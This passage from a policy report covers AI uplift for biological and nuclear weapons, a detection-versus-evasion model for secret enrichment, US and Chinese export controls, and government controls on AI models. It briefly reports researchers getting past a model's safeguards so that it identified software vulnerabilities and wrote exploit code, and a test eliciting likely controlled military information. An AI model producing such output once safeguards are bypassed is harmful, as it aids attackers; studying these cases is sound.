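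The trial also left out several barriers a real attacker would face. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, so participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy supplies without attracting attention. The organisers also split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified, so nobody had to carry a project through from beginning to end. Even with that help, about 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the core tasks.

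The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run. The researchers also registered the main comparison in advance, which would have made it hard to change afterwards.

One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The co-author stresses that the trial covered only novices doing established procedures. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

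### What newer models leave unsettled

The trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year, according to METR. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes new trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between.

The quicker tests also have problems. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about what models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real risks. Those gains are a reason to doubt that the 2025 trial still describes current models, but a benchmark cannot show what a beginner would do with a model's answer.

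*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the trial and gives a more specific reason. It draws on participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and looks closely at one task with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting that step right, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

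According to the notebooks, however, many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent implied by the original count. The people who got the plan right may have been more capable, so better advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41 percent. But the finding weakens the claim that the trial measured a manual skill barrier.

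Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes they found, and that these models handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials might find a larger benefit. This prediction about people is based on the quality of the advice, and the same kind of inference failed in 2025.

The rest of the evidence shows the same gap between advice and laboratory results. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from examples of model output that the models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. There is firmer evidence that AI helps beginners with work that needs only a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices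 with only the internet. It also cites the Hong trial as evidence that AI helps much less with physical work. The two results are compatible because the experiment measured people's answers, while the Hong trial measured what people managed to make.

Newer trials don't yet answer the question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial from November in which novices wrote plans with help from either Reflection's new Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. Nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Such a sample can't really establish that there was no effect. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

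OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that test whether AI agents themselves can interpret raw experimental data, one of the relevant skills. Beginners particularly need help with failed experiments and ambiguous images, so progress on these tasks would matter more than another high score on textbook questions.

Even a clear benefit in a future trial would not mean an equal increase in danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely. A doubling would be very serious, but it is much less than a fivefold increase, presumably because the forecasters thought that motives and other practical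 barriers would still limit the number of attempts.

### Why technology can spread without spreading weapons

Montgomery doubts that new technologies will cause a wave of nuclear proliferation, mainly because earlier ones did not. The essay divides the spread of a technology into four stages. People first get access to it, then use it regularly, then fit it into their existing systems, and finally other countries react. A weapons programme can stall at any stage. It may lack tacit knowledge, competent management, local industry or a clear reason to continue, and a successful programme may provoke tighter export controls or sabotage.

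The main example is A.Q. Khan, who stole enrichment plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, for Pakistan's programme and later supplied technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The stolen plans were less useful than might be expected because they were incomplete and inaccurate, described a design that Urenco had already abandoned, and left out the reasons for the designers' choices. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler designs of their own.

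The network also exposed its customers. Because they used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for. In 2003, agencies tracked parts from the factory and intercepted the shipment to Libya. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed proliferation overall.

That conclusion seems too strong. North Korea made better choices than Iran and Libya and learned to make its own centrifuges, although its first nuclear test used plutonium. Iran's programme was slow but still built up a large stock of enriched uranium. Delays give diplomats and inspectors time to act, but they may fail to use it.

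Users can also question AI, unlike a stolen blueprint. A model might explain an unfamiliar choice or suggest why something isn't working, which is help that Khan's customers lacked. Allison and Herzog expect AI to pass on tacit knowledge in this way. However, a model can explain only what it has learned or can work out, and some of the original designers' reasons may never have appeared in anything it could learn from. Participants in the Hong trial had models to answer their questions, but the answers were often wrong.

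Montgomery's detailed evidence comes from centrifuges and 3D printing, and most of the essay's discussion of AI concerns its use in detecting weapons programmes. The essay is therefore better at explaining why organisations struggle with new technology than at showing what current models can do. An enrichment programme with rival managers and unreliable suppliers would still have those organisational problems even if it used very good models.

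### The race between hiding and detection

Allison and Herzog try to capture both sides of this contest in a single number, the Relative Advantage Index:

**index = capability to evade detection − capability to detect**

Allison and Herzog set evasion at 20 and detection at 50 for 2025, so the index starts at −30. A negative number means the detectors have the advantage. The 20 and 50 express a judgement, based on earlier research, that detection is comfortably ahead, and are not measurements. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, meaning an aid to thinking, and say it is not a prediction.

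Evasion capability then follows an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly at first and levels off at 120:

**evasion after t years = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))**

Here g is the growth rate, which depends on the scenario, and the ceiling of 120 represents limits on materials and production. Detection improves in steps instead, by 5 points after three years and another 4 after seven, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. For example, the IAEA gained broader inspection powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

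The next formula turns the index into a chance of detection:

**chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))**

Small changes around zero therefore have a large effect on the chance of detection. When the detectors are 5 points ahead, they have an 89 percent chance of finding a secret programme. At zero the chance is 55 percent, and when the evaders are 5 points ahead it is 21 percent. At the starting value of −30, detection is practically certain. The result therefore depends mostly on when evasion overtakes detection.

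Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. In the slowest scenario, evasion overtakes detection after about 6.3 years, leaving 3.7 years of the decade. Once evasion is well ahead, about 90 percent of attempts go undetected. Multiplying 3.7 by 0.05 and 0.9 gives 0.17 undetected attempts in ten years, which matches the published result. The same approximation comes very close to the published results for the other two scenarios.

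| Scenario | Growth rate (g) | Evasion takes the lead | Undetected attempts in 10 years | With large early detection upgrades | With more attempts when evasion is far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | Less than 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

The last column allows for opportunism, meaning that more governments may try hiding if it becomes much easier. The rate of attempts can then as much as quadruple. In the fastest scenario, this raises the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years from 33 to 76 percent. Large detection upgrades lower it only to 59 percent. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances this quickly, governments would do better to control the technology itself or reduce countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

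The growth rates are the most questionable assumption. The slowest reflects how quickly technologies such as 3D printing spread. The middle rate is based on the doubling of transistor numbers every two years and the 25 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. The fastest is based on an estimate that some AI capabilities double every seven months. These are rates of technological progress, and a country's ability to hide an enrichment plant may improve much more slowly. If Montgomery is right about organisations, secret weapons programmes could improve at the slowest rate even if AI advanced at the fastest.

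The assumed rate of attempts has a better basis but is still very uncertain. Allison and Herzog get 0.05 attempts a year by giving each of about ten technically advanced countries a 0.5 percent annual chance of starting a secret programme. They compare this with four known secret efforts since 1991, two of which began earlier. Excluding those two gives a similar rate of 0.06 a year. However, the count omits undiscovered programmes, which are the ones the model is meant to estimate.

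The ten-year limit also makes the detection upgrades look more effective than they are. In the slowest scenario, they remove about 98 percent of the risk, but by year ten evasion has reached almost 80 and detection stands at 82. Under the formula, evasion would overtake detection about four months later if there were no further upgrades. In the fastest scenario, the same upgrades delay the crossover by only about four months.

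Allison and Herzog varied six of their assumptions one at a time, and faster AI growth always produced more risk. This suggests the arithmetic is sound, but the ordering isn't an independent finding, because the model is designed so that evasion overtakes detection sooner when growth is faster. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. The formula gives a reduction of only about 6 percent, because the share of attempts that escape detection falls from at most 90 percent to at most 85.

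The model is most useful for showing which assumptions lead people to different forecasts. Someone who expects a sharp rise in secret programmes has to believe both that AI will quickly make governments better at hiding them and that detection methods will be slow to improve in response.

### How AI helps detection

AI already helps with detection. Allison and Herzog describe software that looks for suspicious patterns in trade, shipping and financial records, and machine learning that helps distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes. The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections, including automated analysis of images and video. Researchers are also combining AI with thermal satellite images, which could help find large plants. Early results are promising, but detection without human help remains difficult because countries disguise their sites.

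An inspectorate with a good algorithm still has to check that it works, protect companies' secrets and persuade governments to allow its use, and Allison and Herzog warn that this can take years. Montgomery adds that some attempts to find nuclear activity in news articles missed risks that analysts already knew about. Inspectors will probably need tools designed for their work rather than commercial ones.

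The stepped improvement in the model reflects these delays, but it could be too pessimistic. An intelligence agency does not need every country's agreement to use a better AI model on satellite images it already has. But software cannot make up for inspectors' lack of access. Analysing more images might help the IAEA find the Isfahan plant, but someone would still have to go inside to establish whether it contained nuclear material.

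There is little reason to assume that detection has a similar head start in biology. An illicit laboratory can be small and use ordinary equipment, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate like the IAEA that could use better detection software. AI might still help spot suspicious purchases or an unusual outbreak, but an outbreak would reveal the programme only after it had begun to cause harm.

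## How export controls treat methods and knowledge

Inspectors can find a secret weapons programme only once it has left evidence. Export controls apply earlier, when equipment or know-how is about to leave a country. They work better for machines with defined specifications than for methods that engineers everywhere already use.

### Who controls what

Two informal groups of governments coordinate the relevant export control lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, covers nuclear equipment and dual-use goods that could help a nuclear weapons programme. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items and has 42 participating countries plus the European Union (Brockmann and Héau, 2025, *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*). The participants agree on common lists and guidelines, but each government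 makes its own licensing decisions.

Because the groups work separately, neither is responsible for considering tools useful in both fields. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief from about 2024, noted that neither group explicitly classified advanced AI models as dual-use. Both groups covered software for developing weapons, which CFG thought might indirectly include some AI models.

The United States divides the work further, among four agencies.

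| Agency | Rules | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Export Administration Regulations | Dual-use items and most ordinary commercial ones |
| State Department | International Traffic in Arms Regulations | Military items, including biological agents modified for military use, and related technical data |
| Energy Department | Part 810 | Technology and assistance for foreign nuclear activities |
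| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Part 110 | Nuclear material, facilities and equipment |

BIS's *Part 734* excludes anything that another agency controls exclusively, and names the Energy Department as the controller of technology for producing special nuclear materials, which include enriched uranium. The Energy Department therefore normally controls information about how to enrich uranium. Its *10 CFR Part 810* generally authorizes some activities and requires specific authorization for others. The NRC controls the nuclear material itself and nuclear plant equipment. Commerce normally controls confidential information about producing a listed pathogen, but State does so for military agents. A general-purpose model that can discuss all these subjects could involve several agencies, depending on what someone asks it.

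In December 2024, China's State Council replaced separate rules for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile-related exports with a single regulation that puts the commerce ministry in charge. The ministry normally has 45 working days to decide on an application, not counting time for expert advice or site visits. An official still has to decide whether a particular program belongs on the control list.

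### From a product to a licence

An exporter normally classifies its own product, and the licensing authority checks the answer. Under the US Commerce rules, the decision goes roughly like this:

1. Check that the rules apply. They cover almost everything in the United States and US-made items anywhere, apart from published information and items that another agency controls.
2. Look for the item on the control list.
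3. If it is there, check whether that entry requires a licence for the destination.
4. If so, check whether a licence exception applies.
5. Whether or not the item is on the list, check who will receive it and what they will use it for.
6. If the export needs a licence, decide whether to grant one.

BIS uses the term "EAR99" for items that are subject to the rules but not on the list, and exporters can usually ship these without a licence. For items on the list, the need for a licence depends partly on the destination. For example, BIS applies some nuclear-related controls only to exports to China, Macau or a specified group of other countries.

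The rules also apply to US products abroad. They can cover a foreign program that contains controlled US software if that software makes up more than 25 percent of the program's value, or 10 percent for the most restricted destinations.

Classifying a physical product mostly means comparing its specifications with the figures on the control list. For software, the test is usually what the program can do, or whether its developers specially designed or modified it for a controlled item. Technology, in the legal sense, means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Brockmann and Héau say it is often particularly difficult to classify. Engineering notes have no size or pressure rating to check, as a valve does, so an official has to work out what they would enable a reader to do. Notes containing the settings needed to make a listed valve may be controlled technology, but notes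 containing only its price and delivery date aren't.

Licensing offices also have more of this work than they used to, and Brockmann and Héau found that staff and money had mostly not kept up. South Korea's nuclear export authority uses an AI system to make a first classification of the many items that go into power plants and research reactors. Reactor parts are a sensible place to start because they have specifications, while general-purpose software would be much harder to classify.

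### Published information and research

The Commerce rules do not cover unclassified information once it is "published", meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. This includes information in library books, on open websites and at public conferences, as well as manuscripts submitted to journals for publication. Software can qualify too. Explaining the mathematical methods that the two fields share, such as optimisation, from a textbook therefore normally needs no licence.

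The rules also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion does not cover controlled information that someone gives the researchers to use in their work. It ends if the researchers or their institution decide to keep the results private.

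The exclusions therefore depend on whether something is openly available, not on how dangerous it is. If a university posts a program online for anyone to copy and a company sells the same program under a restrictive licence, only the company's version is subject to the Commerce rules, although the university's version may reach far more people. The usual defence is that controlling public information would do little good and would hinder research and public debate. That defence is reasonable for most science, but it is weaker when a new publication gives people an ability they lacked.

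BIS has made exceptions for some digital files, which stay under control even after publication. These are certain encryption software and files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, its frame or its receiver. The exceptions set a precedent for controlling a public file that automates most of the work of making an item, but there is no equivalent provision for biological designs.

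The State Department's exclusion is narrower and depends on particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research. State's definition, which Oklahoma State University reproduces for its researchers, also leaves out university research that the US government funds with specific limits on who may see the results. Information can therefore count as public under Commerce's rules but not under State's.

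### Deemed exports

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export, even if nothing leaves the country. The rule exists because border officials can't stop people from taking home what they have learned.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation or an email can release controlled technology or source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Letting someone inspect an item can also be a release if the inspection reveals such technology or code. The rule does not apply to object code, the form that a computer runs. An engineer from abroad can therefore use a finished program at an American office without causing a deemed export, but might cause one by reading its source code.

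Under US export regulations, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, releasing technology to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in a heavily restricted country who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. Permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under this rule.

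### Catch-all controls

No export control list can include every item that might be useful to a weapons programme. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the United States introduced catch-all controls in the early 1990s to deal with widely available items. These controls can apply to any item subject to the Commerce Department's export rules if the exporter knows that it will go into a weapons programme.

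"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. Exporters must also resolve warning signs before they ship. If BIS sees a risk that the exporter has missed, it can inform the company that a particular export needs a licence. An official can do this orally but must send written notice within two working days.

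The US nuclear rule, *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* (eCFR), extends to civilian work and covers isotope separation even at a plant under IAEA safeguards. A company therefore needs a licence to export ordinary software if it knows the software will help to design or run a lawful enrichment plant abroad, unless the plant is in a country exempt from the rule.

Biology has no such rule for civilian work. BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* applies to biological weapons in every country, with no licence exceptions. Supplying a vaccine factory does not trigger it, because a vaccine factory is not a weapons programme.

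This difference fits what each kind of weapon requires. Enrichment plants are few and sensitive, so reviewing ordinary sales to them is practical. An equally broad biological rule would require licences to supply hospitals, breweries and drug companies. The drawback of the narrower rule is that officials may not see a biological sale until someone suspects a weapon, whereas they can review a nuclear sale even when everyone involved is acting lawfully.

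Officials also judge the two kinds of application by different criteria. For nuclear exports, they consider whether the item suits its stated use and whether that use suits the customer. They also consider any history of secret purchasing and the importing country's record, including whether it has the kind of export controls that United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 describes. For biological exports, they must refuse a licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to a weapon.

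A separate rule restricts what US persons may do, even when every item involved is foreign, public or otherwise free of controls. CSET gives the example of a US person who uses an AI model to help develop a biological weapon, which would break the rule whatever country the model came from. The rule counts anyone in the United States as a US person, so a British scientist in San Francisco can be a US person under this rule and a foreign person under the deemed-export rule.

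CSET also lists activities outside these controls, including work done abroad by foreigners using wholly foreign products, and the development of an AI system by someone who has no reason to connect it with a weapon. An AI company with millions of customers will usually know much less about each of them than a supplier of specialised machinery does.

### Listed software for DNA machines

Governments can put design software on a control list, and in one case they have. In October 2021, BIS added software for nucleic acid synthesisers and assemblers, machines that make DNA or RNA. The Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, sets out the rule and the arguments over it. The control applies only to a program that meets two conditions:

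- It is for use with synthesisers or assemblers that are already on the control list.
- It is capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data.

BIS was concerned that someone could use such software to make a pathogen or toxin without having to obtain controlled genetic material.

One commenter on the proposal objected to the words "capable of", arguing that a program might have an ability that its developers never intended and its exporter does not know about. BIS replied that a test based only on harmful purpose would be far too narrow and would leave out software that someone could exploit for weapons.

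Both arguments have some force, and both apply more strongly to AI. Developers often discover what a general-purpose model can do only after training it, so a test of purpose would miss a great deal, while a test of capability alone could cover almost every advanced model. The 2021 rule avoids such broad coverage because its first condition ties the software to particular machines. A general protein design tool is not made for a particular synthesiser, so the entry probably does not cover it. The rule is a good precedent for controlling software that runs listed equipment, but it offers little help with standalone design tools.

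Listing can take about eleven months even when the process goes well, as it did for this rule. BIS published its proposal in November 2020, the Australia Group agreed to a similar control in May 2021, and the US rule took effect that October. Under the group's procedure, the measure passed because no participant objected by the deadline. The group's participants now share a common control, and US exporters generally need no licence to send the software to other participants. Base's *ECCN 2D352*, a third-party copy of the US list, still includes the entry.

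Eleven months is fast for an international agreement, but AI companies can release several models in that time. Governments can act sooner on their own. BIS can place an item under temporary control while it decides on a permanent classification, and China can control an unlisted item for up to two years at a time, with at most two extensions. A temporary measure must still describe what it covers, which is difficult when the item is a general method.

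### One simulation package, two customers

An invented example shows how the rules fit together. A US software company sells a package that simulates how air and liquids flow and how heat spreads, with a surrogate model, like the one in the wing example, that each customer trains on its own simulations. A vaccine maker wants to use the package to keep its cold-storage warehouse at an even temperature, and a pump manufacturer wants to use it to design a quieter water pump. Both customers are American companies that employ engineers from abroad, and each also wants to install the package at a factory overseas.

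The software company asks BIS to classify the package. A licensing officer finds that it is neither a military item nor specifically nuclear technology, so it comes under the Commerce rules. The package does not count as "published" because customers must buy it and may not pass it on.

The officer then checks the package against the control list. The package has no special connection with a DNA synthesiser, a centrifuge or any other listed machine. The surrogate model does not change this, because it can be trained on data from a warehouse as easily as on data from a pump, and nothing about it suggests use in a weapon. If the officer also finds that no unrelated entry applies, such as those for encryption, the package is EAR99.

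The foreign engineers can use the finished program in the United States without causing a deemed export. If one of them reads the source code to fix a fault, that would be a release, but it would normally require no licence because the code is not on the list either.

Information that customers add to the package could still be controlled. A vaccine maker may have confidential instructions for producing a listed pathogen, and a pump manufacturer may have drawings for a listed pump. These remain controlled when put into the package, so the company would have to check the nationality of each engineer who could see them, and possibly obtain a licence.

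The remaining exports, to the overseas factories, normally need no licence, because the officer knows of no weapons use for either, and a warehouse and a water pump are ordinary uses for the package. But if the pump manufacturer wins a contract with a foreign enrichment plant and tells the software company that it will use the package for that work, the nuclear catch-all then applies to the same software, even if the plant is lawful and open to inspectors.

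| Situation | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineers in the US use the finished program | No licence | Object code is outside the deemed-export rule |
| The vaccine maker installs it at an overseas warehouse | No licence | Unlisted item, peaceful use |
| The pump manufacturer uses it overseas for water pumps | No licence | Unlisted item, peaceful use |
| The pump manufacturer uses it for an enrichment plant abroad | Licence, unless the country is exempt | Nuclear catch-all |
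| A foreign engineer sees confidential instructions for a listed pathogen | Possibly a licence, depending on nationality | Controlled technology |

Licence exceptions might not help with the enrichment plant. eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* allows exports of some mass-market software, bug fixes and operating instructions. But under the nuclear catch-all, only its provisions on operating and sales information can apply, and only in the exempt countries.

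The package is on neither the nuclear nor the biological list because, however useful it is, a general simulator has no feature that separates a worrying product from an ordinary one. Listing it would require licences for a large part of civilian engineering. The officer can tell whether it will be used to model a water pump or an enrichment plant only by asking about the customer and the project.

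The catch-all rules already cover part of the overlap between the two fields, since either rule can apply to the same unlisted software package. But they depend on what the seller knows at the time of sale. A customer who buys the package for a warehouse could use it for something else two years later, and the seller might never find out.

### AI answers as controlled technology

An AI model can produce information as well as process it, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can be controlled technology under existing law. The legal definitions concern what the information makes possible, so it does not matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

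A model that repeats a public web page would normally be giving out published information, but a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that never existed in one place. A private reply to one user is not itself a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

The Law Reform Institute, a US organisation, tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of military items. Every model answered ordinary questions, with no attempt to defeat its safeguards, with information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute did not make any of the items to check that the information was correct, and it kept the categories secret. The test is good evidence of a real legal problem, but it doesn't show that the models could provide useful controlled information about enrichment or pathogens.

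If a model's answer is an export, the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model. Just Security points out that civil liability can apply even when the company did not intend the export, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model. Complying would be difficult because a chatbot has to reply within seconds, while classifying technical information can take an expert hours. The classification also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, and a user may lie about both.

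The legal position is less certain than Just Security suggests. According to a June 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the definition of technology only "arguably" covers model outputs, and it is doubtful that using a model remotely is an export at all. Without a ruling from the agencies, a company has to guess how much risk it is taking.

Companies have better options for their own staff. Universities, national laboratories and defence firms already use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits, training and audits. An AI company could also log how employees use unreleased models, which may have fewer safeguards than the public versions. These measures would reduce the risk of a deemed export without excluding foreign researchers.

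### Testing AI models for weapons risks

The same rules can make it harder for companies to test whether their models are dangerous. A realistic test needs specialists in weapons risks, many of whom are foreign. Its questions, answers and reports may contain controlled information.

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, write that getting a licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests in weeks. A company can delay its model, use only American testers, or take the legal risk of going ahead without a licence. One round of tests might also need approval from both the Commerce and State Departments for several people of different nationalities.

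Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian colleague, which the law treats as an export to Canada. But they note that Commerce requires no licence to share certain biological technologies with people from Australia Group countries, which include Canada and most Western allies. Both agencies can also issue multi-year authorizations for repeated exchanges with named people, so a company that plans ahead can avoid some of the delay.

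The problem is more serious for information that the State Department controls. The department exempts some exchanges with Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but not those involving controlled information about biological agents. Companies also face difficulties with experts from outside the Australia Group and with newly hired testers not named in an existing authorization.

The rule on US persons forbids services that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. An American tester who gets a model to describe part of that process is trying to prevent a weapon, and Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule should not apply. But BIS has not said so explicitly, and the penalties include prison, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to skip the test.

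They propose two remedies. Commerce and State could issue guidance that confirms genuine safety tests do not break the US-person rule, explains which licences to use, and promises decisions by a fixed deadline. The agencies could also create safe harbours, which give legal protection to organisations that meet set conditions. These organisations could then work with foreign specialists without a separate application for each exchange. Possible conditions include staff screening, limits on nationality, regular audits, and records that the government can inspect.

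Guidance is easier to defend than a safe harbour because it would mostly clarify what the law already means. A safe harbour is riskier because it would let people share sensitive information without an official reviewing each case. The proposed conditions would reduce that risk but also exclude some of the people who have the most trouble now. For example, an expert from outside the Australia Group might not come from a country that the agencies consider low-risk.

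OpenAI made a broader request in a letter to the White House science office on October 27, 2025. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for general authorizations for safety work on all CBRN risks and "other sensitive domains", or for confirmation from Commerce and State that companies need no authorization. Lehane mentions "vetted personnel" but does not propose the record-keeping or audits that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest.

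Covering all CBRN tests together makes sense because companies often run them at the same time. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend this, although their article is mainly about biology. But neither proposal asks the Energy Department to change its rules, which is a significant gap for enrichment because permission from Commerce and State would not settle what a tester may share about producing enriched uranium.

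The evidence of harm is still mostly legal reasoning. Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenAI's request as a sign that companies face difficulties, but OpenAI has an interest in fewer restrictions. Neither document gives an example of a test that a licence delayed or prevented. The concern is still plausible, because companies are unlikely to announce that they have dropped a test.

Export law can also encourage testing, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the company may be responsible for an illegal export, so it has a reason to find and fix the problem before release. Deliberately avoiding the facts would be a poor defence, at least where liability depends on knowledge, because it counts as knowing them. A well-written safe harbour could preserve the incentive to test by protecting the tests but not the later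 release of an unsafe model.

There is no clear sign that Commerce or State has adopted these proposals. Part 734 had no exclusion for AI safety testing as of August 2026, although guidance or a new licence exception would appear elsewhere. Hoefer (2026) reported that Commerce took a much more restrictive step on June 12, 2026, ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the order relied partly on a power to inform a company that it needs a licence, similar to the power in the nuclear and biological catch-alls.

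## Controlling the AI model itself

Catch-all rules work poorly for an AI company that knows little about most of its customers, so a government might instead control the general-purpose model that all those customers use. The United States has tried this twice, with a rule on model weights in January 2025 and an order to one company in June 2026, and withdrew both. China proposed its own controls in October 2026.

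### What a government could control

A control on "the model" could apply to its weights, to remote access, to individual answers, or to the computing power that trains and runs it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. A licence requirement for weights would stop a company from sending a working copy of its model abroad. It would not affect most customers, who send questions over the internet to a model that stays on the company's servers, but it would affect the company's foreign researchers, some of whom may be best able to fix a safety problem.

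A control on remote access would apply to everything foreign customers do with the model, so a government worried about pathogens would also cut off a foreign electricity company forecasting its fuel purchases. The control can also affect many parts of a business, because many companies have built AI models into sales software and programming tools that send requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises such companies to find every one of these connections and work out which foreign employees can use it, even indirectly.

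Controlling individual answers is much narrower. A manufacturer could still ask about detergent enzymes without a licence, but an answer containing controlled information would need one. In practice, the AI company relies on classifiers, which are AI systems that label requests as harmful or harmless, to tell the two apart. This approach also misses help that contains no controlled information. For example, finding a mistake in a simulation program might save an engineer weeks, even though the corrected line of code could be ordinary.

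Computing power is the easiest of the four to describe in a regulation, because chips are physical products with specifications. Chip controls can slow the training of large models and limit who runs them, but they do little to restrict small models such as RoseTTAFold, the protein-folding model.

The following invented cases show which control would apply.

| Case | Weights | Remote access | Answers | Computing power |
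|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer uses a US chatbot to fix a fuel-purchasing program | No | Yes | No | No |
| A US chatbot gives a foreign user controlled information about a listed valve | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A US company installs a copy of its closed model in a foreign data centre | Yes | No | No | Only if it also exports the chips |
| A foreign company rents thousands of advanced chips to train a large model | No | No | No | Yes |
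| A foreign university runs a small protein model that anyone can download | No | No | No | No |

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to the control list. The regulation, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, also limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. It covered the weights of models that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, but not published weights. The rule would therefore have required a licence for a very large closed model that was poor at biology, but not for a small protein design tool, however good it was.

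The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have stifled innovation. Mayer Brown describes the result more cautiously, as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, no control on weights was operating a year later, when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict a model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that the rescission removed the most obvious entry under which the department could have classified the model.

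### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting two of its AI models or giving any foreign national access to them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

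The reported concern was cybersecurity, not nuclear or biological work. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The order matters for enrichment and biology as a legal precedent, because the Commerce Department treated a general-purpose model, and access to it, as something that could need an export licence. The department could try to do the same over another kind of risk.

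Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. In its own tests, every model it tried on the exploit task could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The company had a strong interest in that result because it wanted its products back, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting its position. Lutnick's stated reason was broader than the Amazon report. He wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters article in Dawn.

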